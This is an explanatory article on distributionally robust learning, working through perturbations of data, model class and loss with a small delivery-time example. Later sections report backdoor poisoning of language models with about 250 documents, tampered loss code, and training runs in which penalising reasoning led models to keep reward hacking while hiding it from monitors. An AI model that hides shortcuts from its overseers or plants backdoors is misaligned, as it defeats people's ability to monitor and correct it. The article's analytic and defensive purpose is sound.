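# Distributionally Robust Learning When Data, Model Class and Loss Can All Change

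## Empirical risk minimisation and its three components

Distributionally robust learning is the branch of machine learning that aims to build models that keep working when the conditions of use differ from what their designers assumed. Most predictive models, from straight-line fits to deep neural networks, are trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the candidate prediction rule with the smallest average error on past data. ERM takes a dataset, a set of candidate rules and a way of scoring errors, and any of the three can differ from what the designer assumed. For example, a clerk may mistype a label, a chip may round the model's parameters, or one kind of error may prove far more harmful than its score reflected. Robust methods start from a set of possibilities instead of a single assumption, and look for a model that performs acceptably on the worst of them.

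### ERM as a problem with three inputs

A data point is a pair $z=(x,y)$. The features $x$ are measurements available beforehand, and the label $y$ is the quantity to predict. A hypothesis $h$ is a rule that turns features into a prediction $h(x)$, and the hypothesis class $\mathcal H$ (also called the model class) is the set of rules from which training may choose. The loss function $L(z,h)$ gives a number for how bad the prediction of $h$ is at the data point $z$. If data points come from a probability distribution $P$, the risk of $h$ is its expected loss:

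$$R(h;P)=\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\,[L(z,h)].$$

In practice nobody knows $P$. The designer has a dataset $\mathcal D=\{z_1,\dots,z_m\}$ and uses the average loss on it, the empirical risk, as a stand-in. ERM returns the hypothesis that makes this average smallest:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ R(h;\hat P),\qquad R(h;\hat P)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m L(z_i,h).$$

Here $\hat P$ is the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/m$ on each observed point. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, presented this principle alongside structural risk minimisation, a variant that also controls the size of the class. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) defines the risk in terms of a model family, a loss function and a data distribution. ERM replaces the distribution with the dataset, so its inputs are $(\mathcal D,\mathcal H,L)$, which determine the solution up to ties.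 Regularisation, the usual guard against fitting noise, can work by changing any of these inputs.

Suppose a warehouse wants to predict how many hours a lorry takes to unload from the tonnes of cargo it carries. It has records of three deliveries: 1 tonne took 2 hours, 2 tonnes took 3 hours, and another 2 tonnes took 5 hours. Let $\mathcal H$ contain the rules $h_w(x)=wx$, where the slope $w$ is in hours per tonne, and let $L$ be the squared error. The empirical risk is

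$$\tfrac13\left[(2-w)^2+(3-2w)^2+(5-2w)^2\right],$$

which is smallest at $w=\sum x_iy_i/\sum x_i^2=18/9=2$. At that slope the rule is exactly right once and an hour out twice, so the empirical risk is $2/3$.

As a forecast of performance on new lorries, $2/3$ is probably too flattering. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the general reason, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. For a hypothesis fixed in advance, the empirical risk is correct on average over random datasets. The minimum over $\mathcal H$ is not, because the minimiser adapts to the accidents of the sample:

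$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h;\hat P)\Big]\ \le\ \min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h;P).$$

The true risk of $\hat h$ is at least the right-hand side. So on average, the chosen model performs no better in use than in training, and typically worse, even with flawless data from the right distribution.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf et al., 2026) lists three ways ERM can go wrong: the sample is too small and gives zero weight to regions it missed, the records contain noise or contamination, or the distribution in use differs from the one that produced the sample. The paper illustrates these with reward models, which learn from human preferences to score the output of language models. Annotators see a small portion of the possible prompts and disagree with one another, and users then bring prompts in other styles and languages. These problems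 all concern the data, but ERM also takes the model class and the loss as given, and either could be wrong.

### The same problem with every input perturbed

Pfau and Jung (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, drop that assumption. Their paper is a developer guide that turns the European Union's requirements for trustworthy AI into choices of data, model and loss. Under the requirement of technical robustness they write ERM with all its components perturbed:

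$$\tilde h=\arg\min_{h\in\tilde{\mathcal H}}\ \frac1{|\tilde{\mathcal D}|}\sum_{z\in\tilde{\mathcal D}}\tilde L(z,h),\qquad(\tilde{\mathcal D},\tilde{\mathcal H},\tilde L)\in\mathcal U.$$

A tilde marks a component that may differ from the one the designer assumed. The uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ is a known set of triples, and the analysis assumes that it contains the perturbed triple. The causes of perturbation that Pfau and Jung list include programming errors, rounding, power cuts, interrupted links, failing hardware, imperfect sensors and deliberate poisoning of the training set. They also treat random sampling as a perturbation, since any finite dataset represents its underlying distribution imperfectly.

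The warehouse example is small enough to work out what happens when components change together. Suppose the data perturbation is a typing error that records the last delivery as 14 hours instead of 5. The class perturbation comes from a controller that cannot store a slope above 1.5. The loss perturbation replaces the squared error with the true loss, which is 3 for each hour of underestimate and 1 for each hour of overestimate.

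| Data | Class | Loss | Learned slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | all slopes | squared error | 2 |
| one label wrong | all slopes | squared error | 4 |
| correct | slopes up to 1.5 | squared error | 1.5 |
| correct | all slopes | underestimates cost triple | 2.5 |
| one label wrong | all slopes | underestimates cost triple | 7 |
| one label wrong | slopes up to 1.5 | squared error | 1.5 |

Summing the effects of changing each component separately gives the wrong result when two components change together. The wrong label alone raises the slope by 2 and the lopsided loss alone raises it by 0.5, but together they raise it by 5. Between slopes 2 and 7, a small increase $\delta$ in the slope adds $3\delta$ to the total loss on the two correct records and subtracts $6\delta$ from the loss on the wrong one, so the minimiser is the slope at which the rule fits the typing error exactly. The cap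 on the slope has the opposite effect, because with it the typing error doesn't change the slope at all.

The size of an effect also depends on which quantity one compares. Pfau and Jung note that different measures of deviation give different notions of robustness. When the cap is used with correct data, the slope changes by only 0.5, while the smallest attainable empirical risk more than doubles, from 0.67 to 1.42.

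Pfau and Jung define the joint problem for triples but give no method or guarantee for solving it. When they discuss robust losses, they let only the dataset vary in $\mathcal U$ and keep the model class and loss fixed at the assumed ones. They also discuss choices of data and model, but only as ways to guard against altered data points, such as adding adversarial examples to the training set, discarding outliers, or restricting $\mathcal H$ to rules whose predictions change slowly with the features.

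The perturbed problem describes what ERM would return after the perturbation has happened, but a designer has to act before. To handle changes in the dataset, Pfau and Jung replace the average loss by its worst value over all $\tilde{\mathcal D}\in\mathcal U$. This gives a robust counterpart, which is a training problem where one model, chosen in advance, must do well against every member of the uncertainty set.

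### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) has the same form, with distributions where the robust counterpart above has datasets. It chooses the model whose worst expected loss over a set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions is smallest:

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ R(h;Q).$$

The set $\mathcal Q$ is an uncertainty set of distributions, often called an ambiguity set. Its size determines how cautious the method is. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that using a set containing only the true distribution gives ordinary risk minimisation, while using a set containing every distribution on a given range of outcomes amounts to guarding against the single worst outcome. The usual choice between these extremes is a ball containing all distributions within some radius of $\hat P$. At radius zero,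 the ball contains only $\hat P$ and DRO is the same as ERM.

The idea is older than machine learning. In 1958 Herbert Scarf considered a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that maximises expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra call this arguably the first model of its kind. In statistics, Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, studied how to estimate the centre of a normal distribution from contaminated observations. He found estimators between the sample mean and the sample median that are, in large samples, the most robust of those that shift along with the data. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first general mathematical account of a parametric model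 that holds only approximately. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973 and others revived in the late 1990s, uses no probabilities and guards against the worst parameter value in a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe DRO as a blend of that worst-case focus with the older practice of optimising an expectation. The name DRO comes from a 2010 paper by Delage and Ye. Huber's problem does not quite fit the formula above, because contamination happens before the model is chosen, whereas the formula addresses a shift that happens afterwards, when the model is used. Many estimators from robust statistics correspond instead to the optimistic version, which takes the best distribution in the set.

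### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

A ball needs a notion of distance. The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of moving the mass of one distribution so that it becomes another, as if both were piles of earth. For distributions on finitely many points,

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\pi\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\|z_i-z'_j\|,$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the mass that travels from the point $z_i$ of $P$ to the point $z'_j$ of $Q$. The amounts leaving each $z_i$ must add up to its weight under $P$, and the amounts arriving at each $z'_j$ to its weight under $Q$. For continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum. The version of order $p$, written $W_p$, raises each distance to the power $p$ and takes the $p$-th root of the total, which makes long moves more expensive.

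Suppose $\hat P$ has half its mass at 0 and half at 4, and $Q$ has a quarter at 0 and three quarters at 4. The optimal transport plan moves a quarter of the mass a distance of 4, so $W_1=0.25\times4=1$, and the order-2 distance is $W_2=\sqrt{0.25\times16}=2$. If $Q'$ has half its mass at 1 and half at 5, transporting $\hat P$ to $Q'$ moves all of the mass, but only by 1, so both $W_1$ and $W_2$ equal 1.

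A divergence ball depends on the weights of the points and not on where they lie. It contains the distributions that one can reach by reweighting the observed data within a budget $r$. If the new weights are $q_1,\dots,q_m$, the condition is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\phi(m\,q_i)\le r,$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. The choice $\phi(s)=(s-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence, and $\phi(s)=s\log s-s+1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the two-point example $Q$ has a chi-squared divergence of 0.25 from $\hat P$ and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.13. Both numbers would be the same if the second point lay at 400 instead of 4, whereas $W_1$ would rise from 1 to 100. And $Q'$, a slight shift of the data, belongs to no divergence ball of any radius, since it puts mass where there are no observations.

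Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, criticise divergence balls because a model protected only against reweightings of the training data may generalise poorly to new points. This objection is fair where measurements drift, but weaker where the training data contain every relevant kind of case and only the proportions are uncertain.

### From distance to loss

How much harm a distribution at Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ can do depends on how steeply the loss changes between neighbouring data points. The Lipschitz constant of the loss at a hypothesis $h$ is the steepest such change:

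$$K(h)=\sup_{z\ne z'}\frac{|L(z,h)-L(z',h)|}{\|z-z'\|}.$$

If $K(h)$ is finite, every $Q$ with $W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$|R(h;Q)-R(h;\hat P)|\le K(h)\,\varepsilon,$$

a bound that the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues derives from a classical duality theorem for $W_1$. In the two-point example, a loss that rises by 0.5 per unit of distance has $K=0.5$, and the move from $\hat P$ to $Q$ raises the risk by exactly $0.5\times1$.

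Squared error on unbounded data has no finite Lipschitz constant for any of the warehouse rules, because it gets steeper as the error grows. Absolute error has one. If the distance between two deliveries is the difference in tonnes plus the difference in hours, then $K(h_w)=\max(1,|w|)$. On the correct records, ERM with absolute error again picks the slope 2, with an empirical risk of 0.67. Over a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.3, the risk of that slope is at most $0.67+2\times0.3=1.27$, and it reaches that value when every recorded load is off by 0.3 tonnes in the direction that increases the error.

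The same calculation gives the worst-case risk of any other slope, so one can solve the DRO problem by hand. A slope of 1.5 has a higher empirical risk, 0.83, but a smaller Lipschitz constant. At radius 0.3 its worst-case risk is 1.28, and slope 2 is still the best choice. At radius 0.4 the worst-case risks are 1.47 for slope 2 and 1.43 for slope 1.5, and 1.5 is now the best of all slopes. The records, the class and the loss are the same in both calculations, so the learned rule changed only because of the radius, which the designer has to choose.

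## Classifying what can go wrong with data, model and loss

A radius fixes only the size of a set, so the designer must first decide what kind of set to use. For instance, a Wasserstein ball around the training data gives some protection against misweighed lorries but none against a chip that corrupts the finished model. The designer therefore starts by listing the threats. Most can be classified by which component changes, whether it changes before or after training has picked a model, whether the cause is chance or an adversary, and what any adversary knows and controls.

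### Four questions about a perturbation

The form of the uncertainty set depends on which component changes. It is a set of datasets or distributions when the data changes, a set of rules or parameter values when the model changes, and a set of scoring functions when the loss changes.

Training reacts to a change only if the change happens before training ends. In the warehouse example, typing 14 hours instead of 5 in a training record moved the learned slope from 2 to 4. The same mistake in a record that arrives after training leaves the slope at 2 and only distorts the measured error.

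It also matters when the designer learns of a restriction on the model. Suppose the loss is 3 per hour of underestimation and 1 per hour of overestimation, so that the best slope is 2.5, with an average loss of 0.83. Suppose also that the controller stores only whole numbers and rounds halves up. If the designer learns this after training, the slope becomes 3 and the average loss doubles to 1.67. If the designer knows it beforehand, they can restrict the class to whole-number slopes, and ERM then picks 2, with an average loss of 1.33.

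Whether chance or an adversary causes an error matters because an adversary can choose the error that does the most harm. For the 2-tonne delivery that took 5 hours, the slope of 2 predicts 4 hours, an error of 1 hour. A faulty scale that reads 0.3 tonnes too high or too low, equally often, produces errors of 0.4 and 1.6 hours, which still average 1 hour. An adversary who knows the rule and can shift the reading by the same 0.3 tonnes will always shift it down, causing an error of 1.6 hours. An adversary who doesn't know the rule is no more dangerous than the faulty scale, at least until they query the system and see what it predicts.

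Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to submit queries. Gray-box attacks lie in between. The supremum in the DRO problem corresponds to a white-box attacker because it picks the worst distribution for each hypothesis. This is often too pessimistic about real attackers, but it saves the designer from having to guess how much they will find out.

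The table sorts cases by the four questions. "Before" and "after" refer to the moment when training settles on a model.

| Component | When | By chance | By an adversary | What the adversary must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Before | Annotators disagree about which of two answers is better | 250 planted documents give a language model a backdoor | Some training documents, and later some prompts |
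| Data | After | Snow covers traffic signs, though the training pictures had none | Altered stop signs pass for speed limit signs | Inputs in use |
| Model | Before | A random seed decides between equally accurate models | A backdoor sits in a network's architecture | The design of the model |
| Model | After | A rounding mismatch makes a chatbot drop its likeliest next word | A supplier adds malicious code to a model | The stored model |
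| Loss | Before | A penalty for shortcuts reaches a model's written reasoning | Altered code computes a different loss | The training code |
| Loss | After | Underestimates turn out to cost triple (invented) | Someone falsifies the score that monitors a model (invented) | The evaluation |

The example of disagreeing annotators comes from the reward models that Hanselle and colleagues described. The snow example comes from *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024), and the stop-sign and supplier examples come from Vassilev and colleagues. Both examples in the last row are invented. After training, the loss no longer affects the model, so a later change in the loss alters only how much harm the model's errors do or how they are scored.

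### Poisoned documents and fixed fractions

Robust statistics usually describes contamination by a fraction. An adversary controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, and the training distribution becomes

$$\tilde P=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q,$$

where $Q$ is anything the adversary likes. Early work on poisoning language models made the same assumption, with 0.1% as one typical share. For a large model even that is an enormous amount of text, which suggested that the attack would become less practical as models grew.

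Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard dataset for each model contained about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every configuration with three random seeds. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour, in this case producing gibberish, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

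The researchers compared the perplexity of the text, roughly how unpredictable each token is, with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

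The researchers also resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time with a trigger that switches the output from English to German, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number needed isn't perfectly constant, because attacks needed more samples when many of them were in the same training batch. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Thirteen billion parameters is also small for a current model, so applying the figure of 250 to the largest systems is an extrapolation.

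A fixed fraction of the data is the wrong way to size an uncertainty set for this threat. At 13 billion parameters, allowing for 0.1% of the tokens to be poisoned means guarding against 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in the study. An allowance of 0.001% excludes the successful attack on the smallest model but includes the same attack on the largest. If the adversary can plant $k$ documents, the natural choice is $\varepsilon=k/m$ for a dataset of $m$ documents, which shrinks as the dataset grows even though the danger does not.

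Average loss can also hide a backdoor. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing a share $\varepsilon$ of the data changes the average loss of any fixed model by at most $\varepsilon$. At 0.00016%, that is less than two parts in a million, so a designer who looks only at average loss would conclude that the poison is harmless. Prompts with the trigger carry almost no weight in the average, but they matter because the adversary will supply them later. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. A useful uncertainty set for backdoors therefore has to cover the contamination and the later prompts together.

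### Faults, backdoors and ties in the model

Rounding is the most ordinary way a model can differ from the one its designer chose. Anthropic described a case in a September 2025 postmortem on its chatbot Claude. Some steps of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could give different results for which next token was most probable. The system sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. The error was not in the training data, the loss or the stored parameters.

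Rounding moves a number by at most half the gap between adjacent storable values, but a hardware fault that flips one bit can move it much further, depending on the bit. In the usual 32-bit format, one flipped bit can turn the warehouse's slope of 2 into 2.0000002, 4 or 0. The first change is harmless, but either of the others raises the empirical risk from 0.67 to 12.67. A set that allows every parameter to move by a small amount therefore describes rounding well but does not describe flipped bits well.

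An adversary can also tamper with the model class. In 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that a backdoor built into a neural network's architecture can survive retraining from scratch. Removing the bad records and retraining, the usual remedy for poisoned data, fails here because the defect belongs to the class $\tilde{\mathcal H}$, regardless of which records are used to train a model from it.

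Underspecification needs neither a fault nor an attacker. D'Amour and colleagues described it in 2020: a training pipeline can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently in use. ERM has the same weakness on a small scale, since its inputs determine the solution only up to ties. Suppose the warehouse also records the number of pallets, and every tonne has so far arrived on exactly one pallet. The rules are now

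$$h(x)=w_1\cdot\text{tonnes}+w_2\cdot\text{pallets},$$

and every pair with $w_1+w_2=2$ has the same empirical risk of 0.67. Then a new supplier packs two pallets per tonne. For a delivery of 2 tonnes, the rule with weights $(2,0)$ predicts 4 hours and the rule with weights $(0,2)$ predicts 8. More records from the old suppliers cannot separate the two rules. A small penalty on the squared weights would settle on $(1,1)$ and a forecast of 6 hours, which makes the outcome reproducible but gives no reason to believe it.

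Ben Braiek and Khomh describe how to look for the problem by retraining the model several times with small changes to the pipeline, such as a different random seed, and comparing the resulting models on stress tests. Large differences are a warning about the pipeline as a whole. This method only works if the stress tests include deliveries like the new supplier's, because the competing rules do equally well on the old ones.

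Underspecification fits somewhat awkwardly under changes in the model, because the class is exactly the one the designer asked for and only the member that training returns varies. It is easier to deal with than a hardware fault because the designer can still choose between the tied rules, for example by collecting a few deliveries where tonnes and pallets differ.

### A misplaced penalty and tampered loss code

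In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and a grader rewards the good ones, so the reward is a loss with the sign reversed. Graders don't catch everything, and models learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text to catch shortcuts.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.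 These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

As a rough estimate from these figures, if hacks rose in line with the features that indicate them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would therefore have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

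In the notation of the perturbed problem, the run minimised something like $\tilde L=L+\lambda c$ instead of $L$, where $c$ measures talk of shortcuts in the reasoning and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The model can lower $c$ either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. In a comparable run at Google, the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the added term caused the model's silence about hacking, although it comes from one small run and one comparison.

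An earlier experiment supports the same reading. Landymore, in *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired*, reports that OpenAI researchers deliberately penalised a model whenever a second model found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention to do so. Google changed the loss in much the same way by accident, and its model's behaviour changed similarly. Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors, according to a passage of the safety report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

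An adversary can change the loss by changing the code that computes it, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated in 2021 with attacks they called blind backdoors. The attacker alters the loss computation in the training code, for instance in a library that other people then use, and never sees the training data or the finished model. Inspecting the stored dataset will not reveal the attack, because the records are clean. Protecting against it depends on checking the code, and neither a larger Wasserstein radius nor removing outliers would address it.

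### Where other classifications differ

The NIST taxonomy makes many of the same distinctions. It separates predictive from generative systems, then sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage corresponds to timing. For predictive systems, the capabilities are control of the training data, the model, the test data or the source code, query access, and a restriction on whether the attacker may choose labels. These capabilities cover most of the table's distinctions about components and control.

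Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude accidents from their taxonomy, so it doesn't cover flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. It also doesn't list control of the loss as a separate attacker capability. An attack on the loss falls under control of the source code, along with every other change to a program. The taxonomy therefore has no place for the snow-covered signs or the rounding mismatch, because both were accidents, or for Google's misplaced penalty, which was an accident involving the loss.

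But the taxonomy includes goals that the four questions do not cover. Attackers may want to disrupt a service, make the model give wrong answers, or extract private information. With generative systems, they may also want to get around the limits on misuse. An attacker who reconstructs training records by sending queries does not change the data, the model or the loss, so no uncertainty set around those components covers the attack, however large its radius. Designers concerned about privacy therefore need other tools.

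In *Beyond Generalization* (2023), the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote define robustness more generally, as the relative stability of a target when specific interventions change something else, the modifier. Any of the three components can be the modifier. Ben Braiek and Khomh build on this account but narrow it to changes in the input data. They consider a deployed model robust if such changes, within a stated domain, do not push its predictive performance below a permitted level. This definition is practical for testing, but it excludes rounding faults and misplaced penalties.

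The general form fits the poisoning study. The modifier is the number of planted documents, the target is the text that follows the trigger, and the tolerance is a rise of 50 in perplexity. By that standard, the models were robust to 100 documents but not to 250. The four questions don't include a tolerance, and without one we can't tell whether a model has passed. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that a system supporting clinical decisions should have a much lower tolerance than a spam filter. The definition doesn't help designers find threats, because they have to supply the modifier themselves and could miss a threat they hadn't thought of, such as one in the training code.

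### Cases that fit two cells

Some perturbations can be correctly described in two ways. For example, the warehouse typing error can be treated as a changed record with the ordinary squared error, or as a correct record with a changed loss, which for that delivery is $(14-2w)^2$ instead of $(5-2w)^2$. Both descriptions give the same objective, so ERM learns the same slope.

The size of a typing error depends on whether it is treated as a change in the data or in the loss. As a change in the data, it moves a third of the mass by 9 hours, a Wasserstein distance of 3. As a change in the loss, it adds $171-36w$ to the loss at one record, which is unbounded if the slope $w$ can take any value. With absolute error instead of squared error, the loss would change by at most 9 for any slope. A designer who allows for typing errors in the uncertainty sets for both the data and the loss guards against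 the same error twice, and gets a more cautious rule than the threat warrants.

With random errors in yes-or-no labels, the choice of description can even affect whether there seems to be a problem. Suppose annotators flip each label with probability $\rho$, regardless of the features, and the loss $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A flip turns $L$ into $1-L$, so the expected loss on the noisy labels is

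$$(1-\rho)L+\rho(1-L)=\rho+(1-2\rho)L.$$

When a fraction $\rho=0.2$ of the labels is flipped, a model that is wrong on 10% of the true labels appears to be wrong on 26%, and one that is wrong on 20% appears to be wrong on 32%. Flipping a fifth of the labels looks severe as a change in the data, but as a change in the loss it only rescales the scores, so with enough data the better model still has the lower measured error. This argument requires $\rho$ below one half and flips that do not depend on the features. An adversary who picks which labels to flip would violate the second condition.

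Pfau and Jung give a case in which protection against changed data turns into a changed loss. Take absolute error and a linear rule, and let the errors in the recorded loads add up to at most $\eta$ tonnes across the dataset. The worst total error of the warehouse rule is then

$$\sum_i|y_i-wx_i|+\eta\,|w|.$$

At $\eta=0.9$ and slope 2 this is $2+1.8=3.8$, or 1.27 per delivery. The Wasserstein ball of radius 0.3 gave the same figure for that slope because 0.9 tonnes over three deliveries is 0.3 each. The calculation is the same whether the designer guards against misweighed loads or adds a penalty on the slope.

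A penalty can also have the same effect as a smaller model class, as Pfau and Jung mention in connection with regularisation. Adding $3w^2$ to the total squared error on the correct records gives a slope of $18/(9+3)=1.5$, the same slope as the controller's cap gave. But the equivalence depends on the data, because with the typing error in the records, the cap still gives 1.5 while the penalised problem gives $36/12=3$. Two descriptions that agree when only one component changes can give different results when a second changes too, so a designer who expects joint changes cannot treat the cap and the penalty as interchangeable.

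## Deciding what the protection should guarantee

After listing the possible threats, a designer still has to decide what the system should guarantee when one of them happens. Suppose the warehouse's next deliveries will all weigh 2 tonnes and will either all take 3 hours or all take 5, but nobody yet knows which. A learner that can retrain after the first few arrivals will fit a slope of 1.5 or 2.5 and make no further errors. A designer who has to fix the slope today can minimize the worst-case absolute error by choosing 2, but will be an hour out either way. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, so the error that can be guaranteed depends on whether the model can be retrained after the change.

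### Three aims

Let a circumstance $u$ be one triple of data, model class and loss from the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, and let $u_0$ be the triple the designer assumed. Let $R_u(h)$ be the average loss of model $h$ in circumstance $u$, and let $V(u)$ be the smallest average loss that any model in $u$'s model class attains in that circumstance.

| Aim | When the learner picks the model | Quantity of interest |
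|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | After the change | $\sup_u \lvert V(u)-V(u_0)\rvert$, or the movement of the model itself |
| Robust counterpart | Before the change | $\min_h\sup_u R_u(h)$ |
| Minimax regret | Before the change | $\min_h\sup_u\,[R_u(h)-V(u)]$ |

In *Robust Processing and Learning*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) use "adaptivity" for a system that adjusts to new conditions and "robustness" only for a decision that stays fixed. In their analogy, an adaptive driver measures the fog and sets the lights to match, while a robust driver goes slowly however thick the fog is.

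People often confuse sensitivity analysis with the robust counterpart because both involve a supremum over the same set. If the class stays the same, then

$$\sup_u V(u)\ \le\ \min_h\sup_u R_u(h),$$

because no fixed model can have a lower loss than the best model for that circumstance. The gap can be large. In the example above, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. A team that checks how little the minimum moves, and then leaves the old model running, has checked the wrong quantity.

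### How far the minimum can move

Sensitivity analysis is still the easiest of these aims to carry out when all the components change at once. It needs a distance between classes. The Hausdorff distance is the furthest that any model in either class lies from its nearest neighbour in the other:

$$d_H(\mathcal H,\tilde{\mathcal H})=\max\Big\{\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\inf_{h'\in\tilde{\mathcal H}}d(h,h'),\ \sup_{h'\in\tilde{\mathcal H}}\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}d(h,h')\Big\}.$$

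For the warehouse, $d$ can be the difference between two slopes. If $\mathcal H$ contains every slope from 0 to 2.5 and $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ contains only the multiples of 0.3 in that range, the distance is 0.15, because a slope such as 1.95 lies halfway between 1.8 and 2.1.

Let $V$ be the minimum empirical risk with the assumed components and $\tilde V$ the minimum with the perturbed ones. Then

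$$|V-\tilde V|\ \le\ \Delta+K_z\,W_1(\hat P,\tilde P)+K_h\,d_H(\mathcal H,\tilde{\mathcal H}).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest gap between $L$ and $\tilde L$ over the perturbed data and class. $K_z$ is the largest Lipschitz constant of $L$ in the data among the models in $\mathcal H$. With the loss still $L$, $K_h$ is the Lipschitz constant of the risk in the model, so that $|R(h;\tilde P)-R(h';\tilde P)|\le K_h\,d(h,h')$ for any two models from either class. The bound holds whenever $\Delta$, $K_z$, $K_h$ and the two distances are finite.

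The proof changes one component at a time.

1. Data. For every $h$ in $\mathcal H$, moving from $\hat P$ to $\tilde P$ changes the risk by at most $K_zW_1(\hat P,\tilde P)$, by the Lipschitz bound for a single hypothesis. If two functions never differ by more than $\delta$, their minima don't either, because at the lowest point of one the other is at most $\delta$ higher. So the minimum moves by at most $K_zW_1(\hat P,\tilde P)$.
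2. Class. Take the best model in $\mathcal H$ for the new data. The class $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ contains a model within the Hausdorff distance of it (or as close to that as one likes), and that model's risk is at most $K_h\,d_H$ higher. The same argument with the classes swapped limits the change in the other direction.
3. Loss. With the new data and class in place, replacing $L$ by $\tilde L$ changes the risk of each model by at most $\Delta$, and therefore changes the minimum by at most $\Delta$.

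By the triangle inequality, the total change is no larger than the sum.

This example uses the three correct warehouse records, absolute error and slopes from 0 to 2.5. The distance between deliveries is again the difference in tonnes plus the difference in hours, so $K_z=2.5$. The loads average 1.67 tonnes, so $K_h=1.67$. The example then changes the data, the model class and the loss in turn. The last delivery took 5.3 hours instead of 5, which is a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. The controller stores only slopes that are multiples of 0.3. The new loss ignores the first 0.1 hours of every error.

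| After changing | Minimum risk | Actual change | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.67 | | |
| the data | 0.77 | +0.10 | 0.25 |
| the class as well | 0.80 | +0.03 | 0.25 |
| the loss as well | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The bound allows a total change of 0.60, and the actual change is 0.03. Part of the slack comes from cancellation, which a sum of absolute values can't reflect. Another part comes from $K_z$, which allows for errors in the recorded load. If the designer knows that only the hours can change, $K_z$ falls to 1 and the data term falls to 0.10, which is exact here.

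The conditions exclude some ordinary cases. If $\mathcal H$ contains all slopes, then $K_z$ is infinite, and so is the Hausdorff distance to the class that stops at 1.5. The bound is then useless, even though the minimum may change very little. A designer can usually fix this by bounding the class beforehand.

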